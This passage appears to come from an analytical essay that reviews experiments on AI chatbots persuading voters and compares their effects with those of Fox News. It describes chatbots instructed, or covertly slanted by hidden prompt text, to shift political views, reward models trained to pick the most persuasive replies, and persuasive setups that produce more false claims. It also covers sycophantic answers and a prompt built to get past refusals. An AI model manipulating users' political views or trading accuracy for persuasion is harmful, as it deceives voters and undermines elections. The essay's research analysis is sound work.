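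Afterward, people who had talked to the pro-Trump chatbot were 2.9 points closer to Trump on the 100-point scale than people who had talked to the pro-Harris one, with a 95 percent confidence interval from 2.0 to 3.7. That averages about 1.4 points per chatbot. The gap was larger when the chatbots discussed policy (about 3.8 points) than when they discussed personality (about 2.0).

The most widely reported figure is larger. 404 Media's *Scientists Are Increasingly Worried AI Will Sway Elections* reports that the pro-Harris chatbot moved likely Trump voters 3.9 points toward Harris. The regressions in the supplement also show larger effects among Trump supporters. The gap between the two chatbots' results was about 3.7 points among people who started one standard deviation more pro-Trump than average, and about 2.1 points among those who started equally far toward Harris.

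But 3.9 is a change from before the conversation to after it, in the half of the sample whose answers had the most room to change. Without an untreated group, we can't tell how much their answers would have changed anyway. Someone who starts at 100 can only go down, which is how Lin and colleagues explain a drop elsewhere in their data, among Poles who had said they were 100 percent likely to vote.

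A shift on a preference scale need not change a vote. One of the journal's referees wrote in the *Peer Review File* that a partisan who moves from 100 to 98 will vote the same way. Lin and colleagues had also asked participants whom they would vote for if the election were held that day. The share choosing Harris was 3.1 percentage points higher among people who talked to the pro-Harris chatbot than among those who talked to the pro-Trump one, and the share choosing Trump was 2.2 points higher with the pro-Trump chatbot than with the pro-Harris one. Compared with people's own earlier answers, the pro-Harris chatbot added 2.1 points to Harris's support and the pro-Trump chatbot added 1.4 to Trump's. The analysis of US vote choice was exploratory, meaning that the researchers had not committed to it in advance.

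The effect on preferences depended on which side people started from but, oddly, the effect on stated votes did not. Lin and colleagues suggest that the chatbots won over some opponents and got some lukewarm supporters to say they would turn out. The evidence on turnout fits this explanation. Supporters' stated likelihood of voting rose by 2.4 to 2.6 points out of 100, even though most had started at or near the top of the scale. The attempt to discourage opponents from voting had no detectable effect.

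### Less familiar choices

The same team then ran experiments before the 2025 elections in Canada and Poland, using only conversations about policy. The gaps were about three times as large.

| Election | Gap in preference between opposing chatbots, in scale points | Gap in stated vote, in percentage points |
|---|---|---|
| United States, 2024 | 2.9 (2.0 to 3.7) | Harris 3.1, Trump 2.2 |
| Canada, 2025 | 10.0 (7.5 to 12.6) | Carney 8.4, Poilievre 9.8 |
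| Poland, 2025, first round | 9.9 (6.7 to 13.2) | Trzaskowski 9.5, Nawrocki 6.3 |
| Poland, 2025, runoff | Not asked separately | Trzaskowski 11.4, Nawrocki 13.3 |

The Canadian and Polish figures come from the 766 Canadians and 523 Poles whose chatbot used its standard approach. The other participants used chatbots with some ability removed. Each standard chatbot moved preferences by about 5 points from people's own earlier answers. Among people who had not initially supported the chatbot's candidate, stated votes shifted by roughly 10 percentage points, according to the replies in the *Peer Review File*.

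Lin and colleagues think the US effect was smaller because Americans had already heard so much about Trump, and to a lesser extent about Harris. That explanation is plausible and fits what Kalla and Broockman found for campaign contact. But the countries also differed in their party systems, the date of the experiment and the AI models used, so three elections are too few to tell whether it is right.

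Their fourth experiment supports the same explanation. In the week before the 2024 election, they studied 501 people's views on a Massachusetts ballot measure to legalize some psychedelic drugs. Among the 193 people without a strong view, those the chatbot urged to vote yes ended up 22.7 points more favorable than those it urged to vote no. This time, some participants had a control conversation instead. Compared with that group, strong opponents of the measure became 14.8 points more favorable after talking to a chatbot that supported it, and strong supporters became 5.6 points less favorable after talking to one that opposed it. These groups are small, with only 99 strong opponents, but the effects are far too large to be due to chance.

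Hackenburg and colleagues stayed closer to this end of the range. They recruited 76,977 British adults between December 2024 and May 2025 and asked how far they agreed with policy statements drawn from a set of 707. For part of the study, they chose issues with middling public support so that opinions could move in either direction. Participants had to send at least two messages to be paid and could send up to ten. Conversations typically lasted seven turns and nine minutes. The average persuasive conversation moved agreement by 9.4 points compared with the control group.

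So the average attempt at persuasion by AI moved Americans choosing between Harris and Trump by about 1.4 points, Canadian and Polish voters choosing a leader by 5, and British adults considering a policy by 9. The British figure measures opinion on a policy rather than a vote, and someone persuaded to support a higher tax on sugar can still vote for the party that opposes it.

### What was left after a month

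Lin and colleagues invited their American participants back about 41 days later, and 84 percent returned. The usual summary, that a third of the effect remained, deserves more caution than it gets.

The figure comes from regressing each person's change after a month on their change right after the conversation, controlling for where they started. Lin and colleagues interpret the coefficient, 0.34, as the fraction of the immediate effect that lasted. Their argument for this method, which is reasonable on its face, is that someone the chatbot never moved has no effect to lose, so including that person as if they did only adds noise.

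But survey answers are noisy. Suppose the chatbot persuades nobody, and each person has a fixed opinion that they report slightly differently each time. The regression then predicts the third answer from two equally imprecise measures of the same opinion, one from before the conversation and one from after, so each gets a weight of about one half. The weight on the second is the "persistence" coefficient, which would be about 0.5 even with no persuasion.

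Lin and colleagues defend the method with simulations that leave out this problem, because they treat every change during the conversation as a real effect of the chatbot. Lin and colleagues are right that little else could have changed people's minds in eight minutes, but people can set a slider differently the second time without having changed their minds.

Comparing the two randomly assigned groups after a month avoids the problem. The gap in candidate preference was then 26 percent of its original size, or about 0.7 points, and not statistically distinguishable from zero. The gap in stated votes was still 3.0 percentage points for Harris (interval 0.4 to 5.5) but 0.04 for Trump (interval -2.6 to 2.6). Some of the effect may well have lasted, but the experiment was too small to show how much.

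The British study is more informative because it had a larger immediate effect to track. Hackenburg and colleagues found that between 36 and 42 percent of the effect of talking to GPT-4o, an OpenAI model, remained after a month. In the first set of conversations, about 3 of the original 9 points remained. Opinions on policy issues were easier to move than preferences between presidential candidates, and the two may fade at different rates.

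Neither follow-up measured actual votes. Lin and colleagues rightly debriefed participants before the election to avoid influencing it, so every result depends on what participants said.

### Facts, tailoring and conversation

The experiments give little support to the popular fear that a chatbot will learn what kind of person you are and find the argument that works on you. Hackenburg and colleagues tried three ways of personalizing the chatbot's arguments, including training on participants' age, gender, party and earlier opinions. Together these added 0.4 points to an effect of 8.5, and no method ever added more than 1 point. In Poland, telling the chatbot not to tailor its arguments reduced the gap between the two sides by 1.6 points, with an interval from a fall of 6.0 to a rise of 2.9. The Polish result is compatible with tailoring having no benefit, but it doesn't rule out a moderate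 one.

Argyle, Busby and colleagues (2025) reached a similar conclusion in *Testing theories of political persuasion using AI*, based on two American studies of controversial issues. They compared a generic AI-written message with messages tailored to the reader and with messages that drew the reader into an exchange. Neither approach was clearly more persuasive than the generic message.

The studies agree about tailoring but not about whether conversation persuades more than a static message. Hackenburg and colleagues had some participants read a 200-word message from the same model instead of talking to it. The message moved opinions by 6.1 points when GPT-4o wrote it and by 6.9 when GPT-4.5 did, while conversations with those models added another 2.9 and 3.6 points. They note that this contradicts smaller studies. A difference of 3 points is hard to detect in a small sample, so those studies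 may have found conversation "not clearly more persuasive" even if it was about 50% more persuasive. The effect may also depend on whether the chatbot invites people to think about an issue or keeps producing new arguments for its side.

Chatbots seem to persuade people mostly by giving them new arguments. Hackenburg and colleagues gave the chatbots one of eight sets of instructions, drawn partly from theories of persuasion. One told the chatbot to tell stories, and another to appeal to the listener's moral values. The most effective instruction was to present a lot of facts and evidence. It produced an effect of 10.6 points, compared with 8.3 for a bare request to be as persuasive as possible. Appeals to moral values did worse than the bare request, as did deep canvassing, a technique in which human canvassers draw out a voter's own experiences.

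They also counted the checkable claims in each conversation. Across the eight instructions, each additional claim was associated with about 0.3 points more persuasion. This is a correlation, but an experiment by Lin and colleagues points the same way. When they barred the chatbot from using facts and reasoned argument, the gap between the two sides fell from 10.0 to 4.2 points in Canada and from 9.9 to 2.2 in Poland. Polish supporters of Karol Nawrocki who talked to a chatbot that argued for him under this restriction even moved 3.3 points toward his opponent.

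One referee objected that these instructions did more than remove facts. They also banned rationality and critical thinking, and the sample output compares a Canadian candidate to a ship's captain in turbulent waters and, two sentences later, to a skilled gardener. A chatbot restricted in this way may be unpersuasive for several reasons, not only because it lacks facts.

### Making a chatbot more persuasive

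Larger models were somewhat more persuasive in the British experiments. Each tenfold increase in the computing power used for a model's initial training was associated with an extra 1.6 points. Post-training, the further training that turns a raw model into a usable assistant, made a bigger difference. The March 2025 version of GPT-4o was 3.5 points more persuasive than the August 2024 version, though the two models were presumably the same size.

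OpenAI doesn't publish what it changed, so Hackenburg and colleagues also trained models themselves. They used 56,283 earlier conversations to train a second model, called a reward model, to predict which reply would change a person's mind most. At each turn the chatbot wrote at least 12 possible replies, and the reward model picked one. This added 2.3 points to the 7.3-point effect of Meta's open models. The smallest of them, which can run on a laptop, went from about 6 points to 9, which made it about as persuasive as the August 2024 version of GPT-4o. The method added only 0.6 points to the 9.8-point effect of the leading commercial models. Training a model to imitate successful conversations had no detectable effect on persuasion.

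These results are relevant to concerns that campaigns or foreign governments will use AI to persuade voters. A developer's safeguards can stop people from using its own chatbot for propaganda, but they can do little about a small open model that someone has trained at home.

A statistical model fitted to all the conditions predicts that combining the most effective methods would move opinions by 15.9 points on average and by 26.5 points among people who initially disagreed. These predictions are for policy opinions a few minutes after a conversation, and they are a poor guide to how much a campaign could change votes.

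### The cost in accuracy

The claims were mostly true. An AI fact-checker, which the researchers tested against professional human ones, rated 81 percent of the 466,769 claims in the British study as more accurate than not. But the changes that made chatbots more persuasive tended to make them less accurate:

- Instructing the March 2025 version of GPT-4o to use facts and evidence cut its share of accurate claims from 78 to 62 percent.
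- That version was also about 12.5 percentage points less accurate than the August 2024 version it outperformed.
- The reward model lowered the accuracy of the open models by 2.2 points.
- In the most persuasive combinations, about 30 percent of claims were inaccurate, compared with 16 percent in the average condition.

The evidence mostly suggests that lying doesn't make a chatbot more persuasive. When Hackenburg and colleagues told a model to make things up, it made more false claims but was no more persuasive. Across all their conditions, inaccurate claims had no detectable extra benefit once the researchers controlled for the total number of claims. Chatbots seem to make false claims because they run out of accurate ones when they have to produce 20 facts in nine minutes.

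Lin and colleagues also found no link between accuracy and persuasion. In all three countries, chatbots made more inaccurate claims when they argued for the candidate on the right. The US chatbots had instructions to stick to facts, but one supported Trump's education policy with the story of a Las Vegas mother whose son got into private school through a voucher. The fact-checking model scored the passage 20 out of 100. Making more inaccurate claims didn't make the pro-Trump chatbot any more effective.

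### Larger than an advertisement

Reports on the US experiment often describe the effect as about four times that of a political advertisement. Vargiu and Nai, who refereed the paper on the experiment, write in *AI chatbots can persuade voters* (2025) that AI persuasion works on a different scale from campaign advertising. The difference is less impressive when both effects are measured the same way.

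The usual benchmark is the effect Coppock and colleagues found for an advertisement, 0.05 points on a scale from 1 to 5, or about 1.2 points out of 100. One chatbot's average effect was 1.4 points, so a conversation of several minutes did about as much as one short video. Dividing 3.9 by 1.2 gives a ratio of about three, but this compares the before-and-after change among the other side's supporters with an average over everyone.

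Half the gap in stated votes between the opposing chatbots is 1.5 percentage points for Harris and 1.1 for Trump. Coppock and colleagues estimate 0.7 points for an advertisement, so the chatbot may have been about twice as effective, but the data are also consistent with a much larger or smaller ratio. Lin and colleagues describe their results more cautiously than the coverage of their study does. They told referees that the effects were not much larger than those of traditional advertisements, particularly in the US.

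The Canadian and Polish chatbots each moved preferences by about 5 points, well above the American benchmark. But that benchmark may not be the right one, because an advertisement might also do better in Canada or Poland, for the same reasons a chatbot did. To find out, researchers would have to show Canadians a Canadian advertisement in the same experiment.

Even if a chatbot beat an advertisement in a fair comparison, that would be little evidence about which wins more votes. A campaign can show an advertisement to millions of people during a football game, but it can't make them talk to a chatbot for six minutes. The people who moved most in these experiments were supporters of the other candidate, who are the least likely to volunteer for such a conversation. In an exploratory analysis of the Canadian data, participants who trusted AI more also moved more. If the people who agree to chat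 are unusually trusting, the effect measured in a paid panel is too high for the public but perhaps about right for the audience a campaign would get.

Both effects are also peak effects, measured within minutes of exposure. Each US participant talked once with one chatbot arguing for one side, whereas in a real campaign both sides repeat their advertisements. If both parties used equally persuasive chatbots, much of the effect on the election result would cancel out.

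### Models that no longer exist

Developers have since replaced every model used in these experiments. The British study used GPT-4o, GPT-4.5, Grok-3 and various smaller open models. The Canadian experiment used models from OpenAI, DeepSeek and Meta, and the Polish one used models from OpenAI and DeepSeek.

Lin and colleagues found no significant differences in persuasiveness between the models they tested, but their samples were too small to show that the choice of model hardly matters. In Canada, the effect of Meta's model was 2.4 points below that of OpenAI's, with an interval from 8.5 points below to 3.7 points above. The much larger British study did find differences, but bigger models weren't always more persuasive. The March 2025 GPT-4o had an effect of 11.8 points, compared with 10.5 for GPT-4.5 and 9.1 for Grok-3, both of which were probably much bigger models.

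The finding that facts help and tailoring adds little has held across several models and countries, so it has a fair chance of applying to newer models. Effect sizes do not carry over as reliably, even between versions of a model with the same name. The March 2025 version of GPT-4o was noticeably more persuasive than the August 2024 version and got more of its facts wrong.

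## Measuring the effect of ordinary use of AI assistants

In experiments where AI is told to persuade, the researchers have every participant discuss politics with it. In ordinary use, people open an assistant to write a letter or fix some code, and they encounter its political slant, if it has one, only when politics comes up. They may go weeks without encountering it, whereas Fox News viewers encountered the channel's slant whenever they watched the news.

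Researchers have studied what AI can get people to do far more than how an assistant affects the politics of users who came to it for something else. *What have we learnt about how AI systems can influence people?* (2026), from the UK's AI Security Institute (AISI), describes the first question as the one behind AISI's dozens of studies of influence, which have had more than 80,000 participants.

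### Eight weeks with a slanted chatbot

The closest test so far is a field experiment by Velez, Nikolovski and Kalla (2026), *Eight weeks of stealth AI persuasion has little effect on political views*. They randomly assigned 3,160 people to three groups. In the first, a custom-built chatbot covertly argued against the person's view on an economic policy whenever the subject came up naturally. The second group used an unmodified chatbot. The third did too, but then had one openly persuasive conversation.

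Eight weeks of covert argument shifted attitudes by 0.034 standard deviations, equivalent to 1 percentage point on a yes-or-no question about the policy. The single open conversation shifted them by 0.36 standard deviations, or 21 percentage points.

The two results measure different things. The 1 point is an availability effect, like the difference between the invented towns of Alder and Birch, because it averages over everyone who had the slanted chatbot, including people who never mentioned the policy. The 21 points come from a group in which the design delivered the argument to everyone. Chen, Kalla and colleagues (2025), in *A Framework to Assess the Persuasion Risks Large Language Model Chatbots Pose*, use an older distinction from political science for this. To be persuaded, a person must first receive a message and then accept it. The covert chatbot could have failed at either step,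 and very different combinations give the same average:

| Share of participants who received the covert argument | Average shift among them that gives 1 point overall |
|---|---|
| 5 percent | 20 points |
| 25 percent | 4 points |
| 100 percent | 1 point |

In the first row, the covert chatbot is about as persuasive as the open one, but hardly anyone hears its argument. In the last row, everyone hears the argument but hardly anyone changes their mind. These two cases predict different effects for a slanted assistant in an election. If people rarely received the argument, the effect should grow when a campaign gets them asking about politics. If they received it but weren't persuaded, more questions would change little.

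Researchers can tell these apart by checking how often the policy came up, then comparing the people who raised it in the first group with those who raised it in the second. Both sets of people chose to talk about the policy, so self-selection doesn't distort the comparison, provided the modified chatbot didn't make the subject more likely to come up. Comparing people who raised the policy with people who didn't would have the same self-selection problem as comparing Fox viewers with everyone else.

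The 1-point estimate is also imprecise. If the three groups were about equal in size, the difference between two of them has a standard error of roughly 0.04 standard deviations, before any adjustment for people's earlier answers. The true covert effect could be zero or as high as about 0.12 standard deviations. Even 0.12 is only a third of the effect of the open conversation, so we can be confident that the open conversation had the larger effect, although the size of the covert effect remains uncertain.

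Unlike a slanted news channel, the chatbot in this experiment argued against each person's own view, so it pushed supporters of the policy one way and opponents the other. An assistant with a steady slant pushes everyone in the same direction, including users who already agree and so have no vote to change. On the other hand, the experiment slanted the chatbot on only one policy. An assistant that favored one party across issues would have many more occasions to express its slant.

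Velez and colleagues conclude that survey experiments probably overstate the risk that AI persuasion poses to democracies, because a chatbot can't force its users into an openly persuasive conversation. That seems right for a campaign hoping to reach voters through a chatbot, but is less clear for a developer whose assistant people already use.

Hackenburg, Wagner and colleagues found in *AI out-persuades expert humans in text-based dialogue* (2026) that AI now changes more minds than champion debaters do in text conversations. Tadepalli (2026), in *Where is all the AI persuasion?*, argues that if this ability worked outside studies, we should be able to see its effects on real politics by now, and that there is no evidence of them. Simon (2026), in *AI is a worryingly-good persuader. But don't panic, yet*, also thinks that turning the ability into real influence may be harder than the experiments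 suggest. But a small effect could exist without being visible, since detecting Fox's 0.3-point effect on votes took a comparison of thousands of towns.

### How often politics comes up

Surveys suggest that political use is common. *Most adults think AI is developing too fast*, an AP-NORC poll from October 2026, found that 21 percent of US adults had used AI or planned to use it to learn about a candidate or ballot issue before the midterm elections. *Conversational AI increases political knowledge as effectively as self-directed internet search* (Luettgau, Kirk and colleagues, 2025) surveyed 2,499 people in Britain around the 2024 general election. About 13 percent of eligible voters, and 32 percent of those who used chatbots, had asked a chatbot for political information relevant to their vote.

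Both figures are loose measures of exposure, like asking whether someone saw any Fox News in the past week. The American figure also includes people who only planned to ask, and neither figure shows how many questions people asked or whether the answers favored one side.

Political use appears rare in records of conversations. In *Elections and AI in 2024*, Anthropic estimated that less than 0.5 percent of use of its assistant, Claude, was related to elections, rising to just over 1 percent in the weeks before the US vote. This estimate covers one company's product two years ago, and Claude's users were not a cross-section of voters.

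The two kinds of figure are compatible because the survey counts people and the log counts conversations. Someone who has one conversation about a ballot measure and 99 about cooking and spreadsheets counts as a political user in the survey, but only 1 percent of their conversations in the log are political. Which measure to use depends on how persuasion works. The share of people matters most if a single good answer can persuade an undecided voter. If influence builds up through repetition, as it may have with Fox News, the share of conversations is the better guide, and that share is very small.

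The logs may also help explain the result of the eight-week experiment. A person who has 10 conversations a week has 80 in eight weeks. If 0.5 percent of those concern an election, that is an average of 0.4 conversations per person, and presumably even fewer concern one particular economic policy. Policy questions can arise outside talk of elections, and the participants may have used their chatbot differently from Claude's users. Still, low exposure could easily account for much of the gap between 1 point and 21.

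### Assistants that lean without being told to persuade

*Hidden Persuaders* (Potter, Lai and colleagues, 2024) tested how discussing politics with an AI assistant affects voters when nobody has told the assistant to take a side. The study involved 935 registered US voters and took place while Joe Biden was still running against Donald Trump. Of these voters, 695 discussed the candidates' policies with Claude 3, Llama 3 or GPT-4 over five exchanges. The researchers instructed the models to take part in a political discussion but did not ask them to persuade anyone. The other 240 voters wrote down their thoughts on political questions without talking to an AI.

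Participants divided 100 percent between the two candidates according to how they leaned, both before and after. Among those who talked to a model, the average for Biden rose from 50.8 to 52.4 percent. Compared with the writing group, the effects were 1.7 points for Claude 3, 1.5 for Llama 3 and 2.3 for GPT-4, each with a standard error of 0.7.

People usually quote a larger figure from this study, a rise in Biden's lead from 0.7 to 4.6 percentage points. This figure counts anyone who leans even slightly toward a candidate as a voter for that candidate, so a participant who moved from 50 to 51 added a whole vote. About a quarter of the initially neutral participants moved toward Biden. Each person who switched from Trump to Biden changed the lead by two votes, because Trump lost one and Biden gained one. The figure also compares participants with their own earlier answers, not with the writing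 group.

The evidence that the models' lean caused the shift is mixed. Llama 3's answers were the most pro-Biden but had the smallest effect, while GPT-4's were the least pro-Biden and had the largest, though the differences could be due to chance. Among neutral participants, those who got more pro-Biden answers also tended to shift further toward Biden. But the models adapted to their users, so participants who were warming to Biden may have prompted friendlier answers about him.

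The better evidence is that opinion moved in only one direction. Trump supporters began at 8.1 percent for Biden and Biden supporters at 93.1 percent, so both groups had similar room to move toward the middle. A balanced discussion, or noise in people's answers, should have moved both groups that way, but Trump supporters rose to 10.6 percent while Biden supporters stayed where they were.

Oddly, these effects are at least as large as the average 1.4-point effect of chatbots that Lin and colleagues instructed to promote Harris or Trump. The conversations were longer and one of the candidates was different, so the comparison doesn't show that instructing a chatbot to persuade makes no difference. Potter and colleagues also describe the writing group as additional data, so people may not have been assigned to chat or write entirely at random.

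In *Biased LLMs can Influence Political Decision-Making*, Fisher, Feng and colleagues (2024) set the model's political lean themselves, which makes the cause of any effect clearer. They randomly assigned 299 Democrats and Republicans to a liberal, conservative or neutral version of GPT-3.5. They created the lean by adding hidden text to every message. This text included a position on the topic at hand, so these models were close to being instructed to persuade. Participants knew only that they were using an AI to complete some tasks.

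In one task, participants learned about obscure topics such as covenant marriage, a form of marriage that is harder to dissolve. Most used the chatbot like a search engine. About 81 percent of first questions asked what the topic was, and only 6 percent of people asked for the model's opinion. The chatbot's slant still affected their views. On topics that conservatives tend to support, Democrats who used the conservative version had about 2.7 times the odds of a more conservative shift as those who used the neutral one.

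In the other task, participants played a mayor dividing money among four services. Democrats who consulted the conservative version cut education's share of the budget by 5.7 percentage points and raised veterans' share by 5.5. Republicans who consulted the liberal version cut public safety's share by 6.6 points and raised education's by 5.0. In this task the model commented on every budget, and nearly half the participants asked for its view. People who noticed the bias were influenced about as much as people who didn't, although this is only a correlation.

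These effects are strong, but the opinions involved were weakly held. Few people have a settled view of covenant marriage, and the mayor's budget was imaginary, so the choices had no real consequences. The search-engine behavior is the more useful result, because it suggests that a slanted answer to a plain factual question may be enough to influence people, even without a political argument.

### When an assistant only informs

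Other experiments have produced conflicting results on whether an assistant changes political opinions when it isn't instructed to favor a side. *The Political Ideology of Large Language Models* (2025) compares people who discussed political issues with a model explicitly steered toward a position and people whose model only provided information. The steered model clearly moved people toward its position. The informational model had no detectable effect, and the result was precise enough to rule out the smallest effect the researchers had decided beforehand would matter.

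*The AI's Poker Face* (2026) reports the opposite for voice conversations. Participants placed themselves on an 11-point scale from "not far enough" to "too far". Compared with a control group, an assistant that argued for "not far enough" moved them 0.96 points in that direction, and one that argued for "too far" moved them 0.38 points toward "too far". An assistant with no side to argue moved them 0.37 points toward "not far enough". That is close to the midpoint of the other two effects, as one would expect if the model leaned that way by default and the instructions pushed it to either side, or if the arguments for "not far enough" were better.

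That second possibility is a problem for the whole subject, because facts can change minds without any slant. *Just the Facts* (2026) tests conversations about conspiracy theories. When the AI supplied relevant facts and counterarguments without trying to persuade, belief fell by 11.6 points, with no detectable difference from the fully persuasive version. The facts about a conspiracy theory mostly support one side, which is less often true of an election. But Fisher and colleagues found that, on topics liberals tend to support, even their neutral model moved both Democrats and Republicans in a liberal direction. The free newspapers in Virginia may have had a similar effect, since both the liberal and the conservative paper seemed to help the Democrat.

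A second difficulty is that the effect of using an assistant depends on what it replaces. Potter and colleagues compared a conversation with writing down one's own thoughts, which supplies no new information. A voter who didn't ask an assistant might have found much the same facts with a search engine. In randomized trials with 2,858 people in Britain, Luettgau and colleagues found that researching political issues with a chatbot raised belief in true statements, and lowered belief in false ones, about as much as searching the internet did.

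This is reassuring about misinformation, but it doesn't settle whether AI assistants affect votes, because two equally accurate sources can differ in which facts they mention. It does show that the effect of AI compared with nothing is different from the effect of AI compared with search. A country switching from search to AI experiences the second.

### Measuring the slant

Estimating the effect of ordinary use requires knowing which way assistants lean and by how much. The simplest method is to ask them. Potter and colleagues had 18 models vote 100 times each in the 2024 election, and 16 of them chose Biden every time. But the prompt was designed to get past the models' refusals to choose, so the test measures an answer that most users would never see.

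A test that forces a model to choose an answer can show a political lean where users would mostly get a refusal. In Fisher and colleagues' experiment, the neutral version of GPT-3.5 declined to take a position on 76 percent of the questions in a popular political quiz, while the conservative version declined 6 percent and the liberal version none.

Potter and colleagues came closer to real use by asking each model about the good and bad effects of the candidates' policies on 45 topics. The models refused to describe the negative effects of Biden's policies 36 percent of the time, compared with 17 percent for Trump's. They also wrote about 170 words on the benefits of Biden's policies and 147 on those of Trump's. Differences like these could influence users without their noticing, because users see only the answers to the questions they ask.

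More recently, *The Political Ideology of Large Language Models* placed 43 models on the same scale as American legislators, judges and voters, and *Whose Side Are You On?* (2026) built its test from politicians' social media posts. In both, an assistant's measured lean can still depend on who seems to be asking. *Political Bias Audits of LLMs Capture Sycophancy to the Inferred Auditor* argues that bias tests pick up sycophancy, a model's tendency to agree with its user. If a model treats political quiz questions as coming from liberals and adjusts its answers to agree with them, the test will show a liberal lean that conservative users never encounter.

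An assistant that favors the same side with every user can shift an election, while one that agrees with each user mostly strengthens the views people already have. The models in *Hidden Persuaders* favored Biden with all users, but more strongly with his supporters, so they did some of both.

Developers can avoid artificial questions by examining real conversations. OpenAI did this in *Defining and evaluating political bias in LLMs* (2025) and estimated that less than 0.01 percent of ChatGPT's responses showed any sign of political bias. The company chose the definition of bias and used an AI model to grade the answers. A bigger limitation is that the estimate is a share of all responses, including recipes and code. If half a percent of responses are political, as many as 2 percent of those could be biased.

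## Putting media and AI results on one scale

Studies of media and AI persuasion measure effects in vote shares, points on a slider, standard deviations or support for an economic policy. Comparing AI's potential effect on an election with that of Fox News in 2000 therefore requires a common unit. A convenient one is the change in one party's share of the national vote, in percentage points, relative to an election without the media outlet or AI.

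The conversion takes six steps:

1. Pick one outcome and keep to it. A party's vote share is not its lead, which changes by two points when 1 percent of voters switch sides.
2. Turn scale points into changed votes, using stated vote choice if the study asked for it.
3. Check whether the effect is an average over everyone who could use the source or only over people who did.
4. Multiply by reach, the share of voters in that group.
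5. Allow for fading between the measurement and election day.
6. Give each number a range and carry the ranges through to the answer.

The third step is the easiest to get wrong. An availability effect already includes people who had access to the source but ignored it, so the correct multiplier is the share of voters who had access. Multiplying by the share who used the source discounts for non-users twice.

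### From a slider to a ballot

A pro-Harris chatbot moved likely Trump voters an average of 3.9 points toward Harris on a scale where 100 means full support for her. If 100 of these voters each moved from 20 to 23.9, nobody would change their vote. If eight of them instead jumped from 25 to 75 and the other 92 didn't move, the average shift would be almost the same, but eight votes would change.

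Stated vote choice avoids this ambiguity. Half the gap between the opposing chatbots was 1.5 percentage points for Harris's stated vote share and 1.1 for Trump's. On average, then, one chatbot moved about 1.3 percent of participants' stated votes, a third of what one might infer from the 3.9 figure.

*Chatbots Are Surprisingly Effective at Swaying Voters* reports the same experiment differently. The pro-Harris chatbot flipped one in 21 people (4.8 percent) who had not supported Harris, and the pro-Trump chatbot flipped one in 35 (2.9 percent) who had not supported Trump. These figures are close to persuasion rates because they leave out people who already agreed, but they include anyone who would have changed their answer without the chatbot.

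If a study measures support only with a slider from 0 to 100, the average across all participants is a tolerable substitute for votes between two candidates. In the American, Canadian and Polish elections, the gap in stated votes was 0.6 to 1.1 times the gap in scale points. This is probably because many people answer near 0 or 100. If everyone answered exactly 0 or 100, the average would equal the percentage supporting the candidate. There is no reason to expect a similar match for a slider about sugar taxes.

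Effects reported in standard deviations are harder to convert to percentage points. If opinion follows a bell curve and splits evenly, a shift of 0.1 standard deviations moves about 4 percent of people from one side to the other. For the eight-week experiment with a slanted chatbot, this rule would give 1.4 percentage points for the covert effect of 0.034 standard deviations and 14 points for the effect of one open conversation, which was 0.36. Kalla and coauthors report 1 and 21 points. Since the rule can err in either direction, a yes-or-no result is better where a study has one.

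### Three ways to get a fifth of a point

| Case | Reach | Effect | National shift |
|---|---|---|---|
| Fox News in 2000 | 34 percent of people had it on cable | 0.55 points where available | 0.19 points |
| Ordinary AI use | 21 percent of adults had used AI, or planned to, to learn about a candidate or ballot issue | 1 point from eight weeks of covert argument | 0.21 points |
| Open AI persuasion | 1 percent have a persuasive conversation | 21 points | 0.21 points |

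The Fox figures come from DellaVigna and Kaplan, and the row needs only one large assumption, that the average effect in their sample of towns holds for the country. The effect is already in votes, counted on election day. (With the corrected access data, 55 percent times about 0.31 points gives 0.17.)

The AI rows need far more:

- **Direction.** Every assistant leans the same way, as strongly as the covert chatbot did on its one policy.
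- **Votes.** A changed opinion about an economic policy becomes a changed vote, one for one.
- **Room to move.** The effect is the same in an electorate where half the people already agree.
- **Fading.** The effect of an open conversation lasts until election day.
- **Audience.** People who answer a campaign's chatbot are as easy to persuade as people in a study.

The 1 percent reach in the last row is also an assumption, and 2 percent would double the result. So the near tie shows what it would take for AI to match Fox, but it isn't evidence that AI does.

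The reach to assume for ordinary use is also debatable. The 1-point effect comes from having an assistant available, so it should be multiplied by the share of adults who use an assistant for any purpose. That share can be roughly estimated from the British survey in *Conversational AI increases political knowledge as effectively as self-directed internet search* (2025), where people who used chatbots for politics made up 13 percent of eligible voters and 32 percent of chatbot users. These figures imply that about 41 percent of eligible voters used chatbots, which would make the shift 0.41 points.

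Persuasion rates look very different from the national shifts. If half the people reached are already on the promoted side, a 1-point shift means the source won over 2 percent of the rest (0.01 ÷ 0.50), and a 21-point shift means it won over 42 percent. The corrected rates for Fox, about 3 to 10 percent, lie between these two.

But the covert chatbot argued against each person's own view, so almost no one in that experiment already agreed with it. If the same is true of the open conversation, the correct rates are about 1 and 21 percent. In an evenly split electorate, a message with a fixed direction could win over only half the people it reaches, and both AI rows would fall to about 0.1 points. For ordinary use, this nearly cancels the correction for reach (0.41 × 0.5 = 0.2).

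### Changing the inputs

Response rates from campaigns that text voters with AI give some support to the guess of 1 percent for open persuasion. CBS News' *Campaign texts, now powered by AI* (2026) describes this kind of texting as a growing experiment. In a Wisconsin court election, a group supporting Chris Taylor texted more than 1.1 million voters and over 10,000 responded, Wisconsin Public Radio reports. WNYC's *Some are raising ethical concerns about political text messages using AI* reports a texting firm's statement that 2.5 million messages had led to 20,000 to 30,000 conversations.

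Both are about 1 percent of the people or messages involved. A campaign would have to text every adult to get responses from 1 percent of them. A response can also be a single word, whereas people in the experiments stayed for several exchanges. Tadepalli cites a campaign whose chatbot got answers from 1.7 percent of the voters it targeted. Of those who answered, 10 to 20 percent stayed for an hour or more, which is 0.2 to 0.3 percent of all targeted voters.

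The 21 percent may overstate even the share of people who ordinarily use chatbots for politics. In a May 2026 survey of 1,892 people, weighted to match registered voters, *Who's Asking AI About the 2026 Election?* found that 15 percent were likely to use a chatbot to learn about candidates.

Here is what happens when one input changes and the rest stay as they were:

| Input changed | National shift |
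|---|---|
| Open persuasion reaches 0.25 percent of adults | 0.05 points |
| Open persuasion reaches 10 percent | 2.1 points |
| Open persuasion moves stated votes as in the US experiment (1.3 points) | 0.013 points |
| Open persuasion moves stated votes as in Canada (about 4.5 points) | 0.045 points |
| 15 percent of adults use AI to learn about candidates | 0.15 points |
| Assistants with 60 percent of users lean one way and the rest lean the other way | 0.04 points |

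Doubling reach has the same effect on the answer as doubling persuasive power, but reach varies more. *Benchmarking Political Persuasion Risks Across Frontier Large Language Models* (Chen, Kalla and Le, 2026) compared four leading models from late 2025. The most persuasive, Claude Sonnet 4.5, shifted policy opinions by 18.7 percentage points and the least, Grok 4, by 11.8, a ratio of 1.6. The campaigns' figures for reach differ by a factor of eight, depending on whether a conversation means one reply or an hour.

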